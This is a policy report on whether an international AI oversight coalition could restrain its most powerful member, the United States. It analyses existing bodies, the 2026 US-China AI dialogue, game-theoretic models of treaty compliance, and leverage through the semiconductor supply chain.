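# Can an AI oversight coalition constrain its most powerful member?

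## What an oversight coalition is and who its strongest members are

An AI oversight coalition is a group of states or companies that agree on limits or safety duties for artificial intelligence and on a way to check one another. As of December 2026, nobody has built a complete one, but governments have built what could be parts of one: a network of testing institutes, a treaty on human rights, a scientific panel at the United Nations, and an agreed channel for Washington and Beijing to warn each other of accidents. Building something stronger is difficult, as it has long been in arms control and trade law, because the member whose conduct matters most tends to be the one best able to ignore the others.

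Suppose a dozen governments, including the United States, agree that no company in their countries will train a model above a certain size until outside testers have examined its predecessor. A year later, an American company exceeds the limit, and the White House allows it because it is more worried about China than about the agreement. What could the other eleven governments do? The same question arises among companies if the leading developer breaks a limit it shares with its rivals.

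Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run them. The strongest member of a coalition is the one whose AI capability, compute or wider power most exceeds that of the others. Wider power matters because a state can ignore its partners for reasons unrelated to AI, for instance because it defends them. Several of the likely partners are middle powers, which are states other than the United States and China with significant economic or technical strength.

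A member commits a breach when it breaks an agreed limit or duty, openly or in secret, or leaves the coalition in order to do so. Leaving counts because a government that gives notice, waits out the notice period and then allows the forbidden training run may not have broken any rule legally, but it puts the other members in about the same position as if it had cheated. Leaving is also easier than cheating, so a coalition that counts only cheating misses the easier way to escape a limit.

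Verification covers how members check that the others are keeping the agreement. Enforcement is anything that makes a breach do a member more harm than good, from loss of trade to loss of office. The definition is deliberately wide because no police force has authority over the United States. Without such an authority, the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member keeps it because doing so is in its interest.

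### Four meanings of "constrain"

People who ask whether a coalition can constrain the United States may mean different things by "constrain". They may mean stopping a breach, either by making the training run impossible or by halting it once it has begun. They may mean deterring a breach, so that the president considers the likely consequences and decides against it. They may mean punishing a breach, though the penalty comes afterward and may change nothing about the breach itself. Sometimes the most that anyone hopes for is to make the breach slower or more expensive.

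In practice, punishment, deterrence and delay can occur separately. A government that expects a tariff and thinks the model is worth it is punished but not deterred. Successful deterrence leaves almost nothing to observe, so a coalition can easily claim it but will struggle to show that it happened. The value of delay depends on what the other members do with the time. Six months might be enough to finish a safety test or harden a power grid, but would be worth very little to a coalition with no plan for them.

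American policy towards China is a current example of one party slowing another's AI development. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, though he has an interest in saying so. Even by his account, the controls have not stopped China's AI development, and he said Chinese firms were ordering few H200s while they built up their own supply. Here the stronger party is slowing the weaker one, and it is much harder to say whether a weaker party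 could slow a stronger one in the same way.

This report assesses each of the four separately, because a coalition that could not stop an American training run might still be able to delay one.

### Why the United States is the strongest state

The United States has a very wide lead over China in AI investment. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Those figures miss much of what the Chinese state spends, so the true ratio is smaller than twelve to one, but the uncounted spending would have to be very large to close the gap. The same report counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones.

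The distribution of compute looks similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found in 2025 that about three quarters of the computing performance in its survey of large AI clusters was in the United States and about 15% was in China. The survey covered only a minority of the world's clusters and presumably missed those with secretive owners. All of these numbers predate the building boom of 2026, so they are a reasonable guide to how the countries rank but not to the current size of the gaps.

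The United States has a smaller lead in models than in compute. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a Senate subcommittee that the lead was comfortable in 2020 but had begun to close significantly by 2024, as reported in The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025). China is the only other state whose companies build general-purpose models near the American frontier. A cap on compute would therefore restrain mainly the United States, at least at first, while a cap on what models can do would affect Chinese developers soon after American ones.

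The leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are also American. The company with the best public model changes within months, so a coalition of companies may have a different strongest member by the time its rules take effect. Their restraint also depends on what they expect of China. *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 and warned in the same statement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

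However, which country is the strongest member depends on the coalition. The United States is the strongest member of the testing network described below, and China is outside it. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at its Shanghai conference in July 2026. China has by far the most AI capability in that group, and the United States is the outsider. The others can threaten a member with the loss of benefits such as shared test results, a vote and a say in the standards, but an outsider has none of these to lose, so the coalition has to fall back on trade, supply or reputation.

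Deciding whom to admit therefore involves a trade-off. A coalition of middle powers without the United States could plausibly discipline its strongest member, but its limits would not apply to the companies that build the most capable models. Admitting the United States would bring those companies under the coalition's limits, but it would also add a member powerful enough to ignore the limits.

### What exists in December 2026

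The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies that test AI models, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members run joint testing exercises and compare methods. None of them has promised through the network to limit anything, so the United States has no commitment to breach, and the others would have no remedy if it withdrew its institute. The work still matters to a future coalition because members who cannot agree on how to measure a model's abilities will not agree on whether somebody has exceeded a limit.

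The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the multilateral arrangement closest to hard law. The Council, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed at once. A state is bound by the treaty's duties only once it ratifies. Those duties concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and each party may choose how to deal with private companies. Parties report on what they have done and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty provides for no fines or inspectors and sets no limit on training a frontier model. Because activities that protect national security fall entirely outside it, the treaty would do little to stop a president who wanted to allow a dangerous training run on those grounds.

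The United Nations has universal reach but very little authority over AI. According to Brookings, in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026), all 193 member states met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They had a first report from the new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set up the panel to assess evidence without prescribing policy, and the dialogue is a forum for discussion. Neither can order a state to do anything. The panel could provide a finding that does not come from a rival government, which might make a breach more embarrassing, but only for a government that cares what the panel thinks.

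Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, likely to be based in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to coordinate national rules and spread access to AI. The proposal included no inspectors or penalties. Even if China added them, they would bind only states that joined, and it is hard to imagine the present American government joining.

### Two American positions

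The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI and supports direct talks with China. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of the technology. President Trump has also opposed slowing down. He told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins," ABC News reported.

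Yet in the same month he agreed with President Xi Jinping to set up a standing dialogue on AI risk. The two positions are more consistent than they seem, because the administration objects to bodies in which other states could outvote or instruct it, and a two-party dialogue gives neither side that power, since either can end the talks at any time. That is presumably a good part of its appeal. It also means that the United States has accepted the form of cooperation that gives the other side the least leverage over it.

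China has its own reasons to want some check on the United States. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told ThePrint that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States sufficiently regulates its most advanced models. An oversight coalition exists to handle this kind of situation, where a weaker party is worried about the conduct of a stronger one.

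### The US-China dialogue and what November produced

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official AI dialogue, their governments' first since May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Officials held the first round in September as part of wider trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

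*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts. They match closely, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. The White House had said that both sides agreed to use Trump's term. The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but it would matter for a limit, because the members would need one text that defined which systems the limit covered.

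The channel has larger gaps. It was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify how the channel would be staffed or what steps would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

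Whether the promised November exchange took place depends on whether the leaders' own conversation about AI counts. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, including an exchange of methods for testing models, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries' new trade council, which met by video on 13 November, was a plausible setting for the exchange because the September round had taken place within trade talks. But the Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026), lists tariffs and farm trade and does not mention AI. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met for about an hour on 19 November, but no readout of a separate round between officials had surfaced by early December.

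The summit produced two statements of principle, both known mainly from American accounts. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it. Bessent reported the other principle, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

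AsiaOne reported that Bessent, in a single interview, described that pledge as covering any military decision and also as covering only the launch of a major operation. Using a drone that picked its own target in a skirmish would violate only the broader version. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

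There is still a case for taking the channel seriously. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, told ThePrint before the September summit that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point, even if other results were limited. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' rapport. Both points are about avoiding misunderstanding, which a hotline can do without any power to enforce. It offers much less protection against a deliberate breach, because it cannot stop or slow a training run and neither government has announced a penalty for staying silent. At most, a government caught hiding a serious incident would be in a somewhat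 worse position because it had broken a specific undertaking to the other.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

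## Calculating whether breaking the agreement pays

Whether a self-enforcing agreement holds depends on how each member weighs what it would gain by breaking the agreement against what it would probably lose. The International Court of Justice does little to change that calculation. A country can decline to appear before the court and can ignore the judgment if it loses, according to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency.

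### The compliance test

Call the gain from a breach b. For a frontier developer's government this might be the commercial and military value of a model that no rival has. Let p be the chance that the other members detect the breach, L the penalty they would then impose, and V the value of the future cooperation that the cheating member would lose. The member keeps the agreement when

b ≤ p(L + V)

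The chance of detection multiplies V as well as L because a member that cheats undetected keeps benefiting from cooperation.

If cooperation brings the member a benefit of c every year from next year on, and each year counts for a fraction d of the year before it, then V = dc + d²c + d³c + … = dc/(1−d). The discount factor d is lower if the member is more impatient or if the arrangement is more likely to end anyway.

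Suppose a breach is worth 10 to the United States in arbitrary units, cooperation is worth 2 a year, and d is 0.9. V is then 18. If the penalty is 7, the United States loses 25 when a breach is detected, so it complies as long as the chance of detection is at least 10/25, or 0.40. This means the coalition can deter breaches even if it would miss up to 60 percent of them.

| Situation | Cost of a detected breach | Chance of detection needed |
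|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 25 | 0.40 |
| No penalty, only lost cooperation | 18 | 0.56 |
| Less weight on the future (d = 0.8) | 15 | 0.67 |
| Breach halves what the others can later do | 12.5 | 0.80 |
| Very little weight on the future (d = 0.5) | 9 | No chance is high enough |
| Breach halves what the others can later do, and there is no penalty | 9 | No chance is high enough |

Nobody has measured b or V for a real government, so the numbers are useful only for seeing how the parts of the calculation interact. The discount factor matters more than one might expect, because a president who thinks AI will settle the balance of power within three years has little reason to value cooperation in the 2030s. The governments that take AI most seriously may therefore be the hardest to keep in the agreement with promises of future benefits.

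Open withdrawal needs no detection, so p is 1. With the starting numbers, the United States would gain 10 by leaving and lose 25, or 18 if an exit clause spared it the penalty, so it stays in either case.

### When a breach brings a decisive lead

All of this assumes that the other members can hurt the United States as much after a breach as before it. That assumption is usually safe in trade but may fail in AI, because a state with a much better model might replace what its partners withhold, or become so useful to them that they stop withholding it.

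If the lead halves the other members' later leverage, the leading member loses 12.5 instead of 25 from a detected breach, and the chance of detection needed to deter a breach doubles to 0.80. If the lead removes 60% of their leverage, detection has to be certain, and if it removes more, even certain detection isn't enough. A lead far short of world domination can therefore be decisive for the coalition. The lead also changes the calculation for open withdrawal. With no penalty, the member loses 9 and gains 10 by leaving now.

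The coalition has to detect a breach while it can still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that agree to pause frontier development. In the main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each side, a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer is worth 3.2 to the cheater, and an open race is worth 1.0. Successful cheating therefore gains a side 0.7, while being detected in time lowers its payoff by 2.2. Deterring a breach at the start of the pause thus requires about a 32% chance of timely detection (0.7 / 2.2). At that level, 68% of attempted breaches would still succeed, so a coalition that wanted to stop breaches as well as deter them would need far better monitoring.

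Gan's more troubling result is that the protection does not last. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. A rival six months behind a frozen leader needs 12 months to catch up if it starts when the pause begins, but only 5.74 months if it starts two years later, even though the visible gap is the same. Monitors then have less time to find a breach, so they have to monitor more intensively, and after about 19 months this costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start.

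Those dates mostly concern cheating by the weaker side. For a breach by the leader, Gan assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 12.4 months. Between equally matched sides, with the same monitoring cost, it is never worthwhile if a six-month lead is enough to be decisive. Gan says the payoffs are illustrative, so the dates deserve little weight. The finding that the agreement weakens over time seems more reliable, because it follows from chips accumulating while the rules stay the same. A training limit that was safe to sign in 2027 could be unsafe by 2029, so its designers would need to schedule tighter monitoring in advance.

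They could also try to make b smaller. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes choosing the agreement that would least raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. In the toy example, cutting b from 10 to 5 lowers the required detection chance from 0.80 back to 0.40, exactly offsetting the halving of the others' leverage. Gan finds that making cooperation more valuable has a similar benefit. If both sides also commit to the same safety research, the agreement in the main example lasts about 25 months instead of 19.

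### Whether the others would carry out the threat

The penalty L exists only if other governments impose it, and each will weigh whether to take part. Suppose a joint penalty by the eleven partners in the earlier example would almost certainly bring the United States back into compliance, that this is worth 10 to each partner, and that each loses 3 by taking part. If all eleven join, each is better off by about 7. But a single partner adds only about nine percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth 0.9 to it. That is less than the 3 it loses, so each would rather let the others act. If they all reason this way, there is no penalty, and if the White House expects this, it will treat L as zero.

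*After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) describes the same problem in trade, where the harm from one country's violation is often spread across so many others that none of them finds retaliation worthwhile. By 1984, governments had used the retaliation provisions of the world trade agreement only once, to little effect.

Withdrawing cooperation also has a weakness as a punishment, because it would hurt the partners as well as the United States. After a breach, everyone might prefer to forgive and carry on. Economists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if its punishments would be carried out despite this temptation. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) builds this requirement into a model of treaties that no third party can enforce. In a worked version of Barrett's model, FAO states the requirement as two conditions: no country can gain by cheating, and the countries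 that punish a cheat have no reason to renegotiate. Most discussion of AI agreements concentrates on the first condition. The second may be harder to meet here, because partners that cut off the United States would give up its test results and perhaps access to its best models, and Washington could offer to return on slightly improved terms. The partners would deter a breach more effectively with a mild penalty they would keep up than with a severe one they would drop within a month.

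Resuming the race is an especially doubtful threat, because the more dangerous countries think a race would be, the less credible it is that they would start one. The threat is credible in Gan's main example, where a country gets 1.0 if it responds to a breach and 0.6 if it does nothing, but that example assumes a fairly low risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario where a full race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the paused leader preferred to let the cheating follower get ahead, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. The threat became credible only after six months of safety research had made a race more survivable, and the agreement's benefits then outweighed its drawbacks for only about four months.

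If the United States broke the agreement, most of its partners could not threaten to restart their own frontier AI programmes, because they have none. China has one, but a coalition of middle powers would need penalties outside AI development.

### Why a dominant state might accept limits at all

So far the benefit of cooperation, c, has just been a number. Two well-known theories offer possible reasons why c might be large for a state that could do as it liked.

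In his book, Keohane asked whether economic cooperation could survive the decline of the American dominance that had helped create it. He argued that it could, because international regimes, the shared rules and procedures that governments come to expect of one another in some area, are easier to maintain than to create. An existing regime supplies information and working contacts that would be hard to replace. A government that breaks its rules also risks retaliation on other issues and a reputation that makes future agreements harder to get. In the test, shared information raises p, links to other issues raise L, and reputation raises V.

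In Keohane's account, the United States followed the Bretton Woods monetary rules for some years even where they restricted it. It broke them unilaterally in August 1971, so the rules had delayed the strongest member but not stopped it. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that an American government might keep to existing limits that it would not agree to create. A coalition should therefore be ready to write such limits at a rare favourable moment, perhaps after a serious accident.

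Keohane notes in a footnote that reputation gives a government a reason to obey only if its violations are not secret and the others can still retaliate effectively. This qualification matters more for AI than it did for trade, because a country that cheats on a training limit might gain the power to ignore retaliation, which a country that cheats on import quotas rarely does.

Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) looks at the question from the leading state's side. After the Second World War, the United States could have dominated its allies or withdrawn, but it built institutions that set some limits on its own power. Ikenberry explains this as a bargain. The leading state gives up some freedom of action, which eases the other states' fear that it will dominate or abandon them, and in return they commit to an order that it largely designed. Such an order would "limit the returns to power",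 so that no state can turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one. The leader gives up gains today to protect its position later, when it may be weaker.

The fairly definite prediction for AI is that the United States should want binding rules while it is still ahead, if it expects its lead to shrink. Both Kratsios and Amodei have warned that it might. But a government that expects AI to make its lead permanent has no later weakness to insure against, and Trump has said that whoever wins with AI wins, which suggests this expectation. Ikenberry's cases also come from the aftermath of great wars, when the old order had been destroyed. According to the theory, democracies bind themselves more credibly than other states do, which is encouraging for a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies but much less so for an agreement with China. Even among democracies the bargain can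 fail, as it did in 1919.

### Why deep limits need enforcement

Supporters of international agreements often point out that countries keep most of them with little enforcement. Abram and Antonia Chayes, prominent defenders of this view, attributed most violations to vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and recommended consultation and transparency over punishment. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance is high but argues that this doesn't show enforcement is unnecessary, because countries mostly choose to sign treaties that require little of them.

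Their key concept is depth, how far an agreement makes a state depart from what it would have done without it. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100% when they don't cooperate, and the discount factor is 0.95. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% will hold if cheating ends cooperation for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. Even the threat of ending cooperation permanently can sustain a cut of at most about 37%.

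The arms control record fits this reasonably well. SALT II, the US-Soviet arms treaty of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%, so neither side had much reason to cheat. Downs and colleagues acknowledge some awkward exceptions. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole category of weapons, and START cut strategic warheads by about 40%, both without enforcement provisions. They reply that these cuts may have been shallower than they looked, because the Soviet political system that would have built the weapons was disappearing. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since nobody can observe what a surviving Soviet Union would have done.

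Depth also differs between members. A cap on training runs would be shallow for a country with no frontier developer, which would have stayed under it anyway, and very deep for the United States. If eleven of a coalition's twelve members had no frontier developer, their perfect compliance would be no evidence that the cap would hold. Similarly, American participation in today's testing network is little evidence of how Washington would treat a limit on training.

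Downs and colleagues also predict that political leaders will negotiate for penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when domestic pressure becomes intense. American negotiators would presumably want the same for a training limit. One response they consider is to keep membership small by admitting only countries that are unlikely to need to cheat often, so that members can agree on deeper rules. For a training limit, that would probably mean leaving out the United States, with the trade-off already described.

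Barrett found that when many countries share a resource, self-enforcing environmental treaties can do little better than no cooperation at all. This looks like less of a problem for frontier AI, since restraint by two countries would cover nearly all of it. But punishing an American breach would require many individually small countries to act together, so enforcement would face the same collective problem.

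### The realist reply

Realists doubt that the institution adds much in any of these cases. Mearsheimer (1994) argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. On this view, the United States would join an AI coalition on terms that suited it and leave or ignore the coalition when those terms no longer did, so years of compliance would show only that its interests and the terms had not yet conflicted.

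*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes the underlying fear. Each state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's capability weighted by how intense the rivalry is. A state that slows down alone to improve safety loses security, so both cut safety to the minimum. This result depends largely on the formula leaving out the harm from a catastrophe. However, if the weight on the rival's capability is exactly one and both sides give up the same amount of capability, neither loses security. A state that cares only about its relative position can therefore accept an equal limit on both sides, but it will resist one that falls mainly on itself, as a compute cap would fall on the United States.

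It is hard to judge whether the historical evidence supports realists or their critics. According to Ikenberry, balance-of-power theory led Mearsheimer and others to expect NATO to weaken once the Soviet threat had gone, but it persisted. Ruggie, replying to Mearsheimer, noted that American policymakers after the Second World War had pursued institutional aims as well as strategic ones, against realist opposition. But an alliance can last for decades without making its leader act against its interests, so a better test is whether a dominant state has kept a rule that hurt it. According to Keohane, the United States did so for some years under Bretton Woods and then stopped. Realists can cite the fact that it stopped, while Keohane can cite the years in which it complied. A similar period of compliance might be enough for a coalition that hopes only to slow down a dangerous training run.

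### When the strongest member fears the technology

The strongest member has its own reason to comply if it thinks a breach would endanger itself. If a training run seems more likely to produce a disaster than an advantage, b is negative, and the member complies even when p is zero.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when each of two states would choose to race towards superintelligence rather than pause. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at nearly all economically relevant work. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both states. The outcome depends on how bad each state thinks the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning, how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner takes, and how certain each state is that superintelligence is possible.

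In a simplified calculation, racing guarantees victory unless catastrophe comes first, and pausing brings neither gain nor loss. With an 85% chance of victory and a 15% chance of catastrophe, racing becomes worse than pausing once the catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good (0.85 divided by 0.15). A government that took human extinction seriously would easily judge the catastrophe to be that bad, but one that pictured a damaging, recoverable accident might not.

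If both states are sufficiently afraid, both pause without enforcement. With somewhat less fear, each wants to pause only if the other does. A state then loses by breaking the agreement while its rival is pausing, but gains once the rival races, so the coalition's main job is to reassure each state that the other is pausing. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Barrett's later work is encouraging here. As Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) summarises it, states struggle to enforce cooperation but find it relatively easy to coordinate.

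When both states are even less afraid, they race even if they recognise that the race will probably end badly. Roussel and colleagues find that this is most likely when the two are nearly level, which is worrying because Chinese models are close to American ones. A wide lead makes it safer for the leader to pause, but it also makes it harder for anyone else to force the leader to pause.

The model has one more outcome, in which the leader is frightened enough to pause but the follower is not, so the follower races to overtake. The coalition would then have to restrain the weaker state. If the coalition failed and the gap closed, the leader might start racing again.

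Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing, citing open letters, expert surveys and opinion polls. Several of them work at or with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their evidence mostly concerns researchers and the public, but the test depends on what a president believes. A new safety technique or an election could change that belief and turn b from negative to positive within months, leaving a coalition that had relied on American fear with no penalties ready.

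## Finding what the strongest member needs from the others

A penalty for the United States has to come from something that Americans want and other members control. The chip supply chain is the obvious candidate, because American companies design most of the chips behind frontier AI and foreign companies manufacture nearly all of them. But those manufacturers depend on American customers, parts and software, so before cutting off supply, a government has to consider what Washington could cut off in return.

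A map of dependence therefore has to show how each side depends on the other. For each product, it should show how much comes from one country, how long the buyer would need to replace it, how soon the buyer would feel the loss, and what the supplier would lose by withholding it. Market share is the easiest of these to find, but it can mislead. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Singapore has 98% of the market for integrated assembly tools, which gives it a chokepoint by that definition, but Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* cautions that some chokepoints matter more strategically than others.

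### The chip supply chain, stage by stage

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto a coated wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that use it. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* explains why ASML would be so hard to copy. Each EUV light source has more than 450,000 components, only Zeiss of Germany makes the mirrors, and the engineers who keep the machines running learn much of their skill on the job. But ASML also depends on the United States. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light sources in San Diego, and ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.

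Japan supplies 26% of the world's chipmaking equipment and 12% of the materials, according to Evertiq (2025). Its share of some specialized products is far higher. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an anonymous analysis from closelooknet, puts Japan's share of photoresists, the coatings that react to light in lithography, at over 90%, though that figure is hard to check. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes an insulating film used in the packages of advanced chips.

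South Korea's strength is memory chips. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of this market, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to SamMobile (2026). The Korean lead is smaller in DRAM, the wider category of working memory, where Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts the two Korean companies at a combined 63% and Micron at 24%.

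Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates about 90% of the world's advanced chips. The United States has only 10% of all wafer fabrication, by Evertiq's count, but 51% of chip design, 68% of design software and related intellectual property, and 47% of equipment. Nvidia alone holds an estimated 88% of the market for AI processors, according to TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy*.

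| What the United States would lose | Main foreign supplier | Share | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | 100% | Over 10 years for the German optics alone |
| Insulating film for chip packages | Japan (Ajinomoto) | Nearly all | Over 5 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | About 83% | 6–18 months if only SK Hynix stopped; longer if both did |
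| Advanced chip fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC) | About 90% | Over 4 years, even with TSMC's help |

The replacement times are much less reliable than the shares. The first three come from The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online guide. Its figure for memory assumes that Samsung and Micron would make up part of the shortfall, which Samsung could not do if South Korea stopped exports. The last is an inference from TSMC's plant in Arizona, which the company announced in May 2020 and brought into volume production in late 2024. A hostile cut-off would presumably mean building such a plant without TSMC's engineers.

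A Taiwanese embargo would also be hard to limit to the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, which Nvidia sells around the world. If TSMC stopped, the other members would lose their supply of new Nvidia chips along with the Americans. They could avoid this only if Nvidia agreed to sell to them and not to American companies, and Washington would be very unlikely to allow that.

### A supply cut leaves installed chips running

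Cutting off the supply of new chips doesn't affect the chips already in data centres. According to Epoch AI's 2025 survey, about three quarters of those are in the United States and 15% are in China. Europe has under 5%, according to Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute (cited in DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026). If these figures are roughly right, all the countries outside the United States and China together hold about a tenth of the total.

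How soon a supply cut would reduce AI chip deliveries depends on where in the chain it falls. Epoch AI estimates that the main processor dies leave fabrication about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and that manufacturers need the memory at least eight weeks before shipping. Halting Taiwanese fabrication would reduce deliveries after about four months, if TSMC allowed half-finished chips to be completed. Halting Korean memory supplies could take about two months to have an effect, or longer if buyers had stockpiled memory.

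EUV machines are the hardest chokepoint to replace, but halting their export would be among the slowest measures to have an effect, because chipmakers would keep making chips with the machines they already own. A halt would mostly limit how much capacity they could add in later years. ASML could do faster damage by withdrawing the engineers who work alongside its machines, but most of that damage would fall on TSMC.

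Suppose American compute is doubling every year when TSMC stops making chips. Over the next 16 weeks, chips already in production increase American compute by about 24%, and then growth ends. After a year, the United States has 1.24 times its original compute instead of twice as much, or 38% less than it would otherwise have had. However, it can still do any training run that fits on the chips it already owns.

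A supply cut is therefore much better at delaying the next generation of models than at stopping a training run that is about to begin. As a deterrent, it has the same weakness as lost cooperation, because a president who expects the race to end soon will care less about next year's chips.

### What the United States can withhold

Washington can cut off many of the same countries faster. American companies sell nearly all the AI processors that other members use, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold well over 60% of the world's cloud computing market, according to TRENDS. A government can lose access to a cloud service or a model within hours.

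Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects Washington to react even to a modest joint effort by Europe, Japan and South Korea to build their own AI capacity. It could attach licence conditions to advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, apply pressure through security relationships, or use its trade law to put tariffs on semiconductors. Even Noetra, a Japanese venture to build AI for robots and factories that is meant to reduce Japan's dependence, would need American hardware from the start, because it plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

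Military protection may be the strongest source of American leverage, although it has nothing to do with AI. President Trump threatened to cut off arms for Ukraine when he wanted European help in reopening the Strait of Hormuz, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Similar pressure would affect Taiwan and South Korea most. Both rely on the United States for protection against a hostile neighbour, and they control the stages of the supply chain where withholding supplies would work fastest. The Netherlands faces less military danger, but withholding what it supplies would take longer to have an effect.

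Washington might also try to keep a coalition from forming. It leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that works on AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which said that states could not combine Pax Silica's commitments with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. No one has confirmed that the letter was sent. Its likely target was China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, but the wording would also cover an oversight coalition that set limits Washington disliked.

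### How US law reaches goods made abroad

The United States claims authority over many products that never enter its territory. Under some rules, a seller needs a US licence to ship a product to certain buyers if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The Commerce Department can set that share at zero.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Commerce Department can require a licence for a good made entirely abroad if the manufacturer used specified American technology, software or equipment. Designers and factories almost always use some of these for advanced chips, so the rule covers nearly all such chips. When the department extended the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

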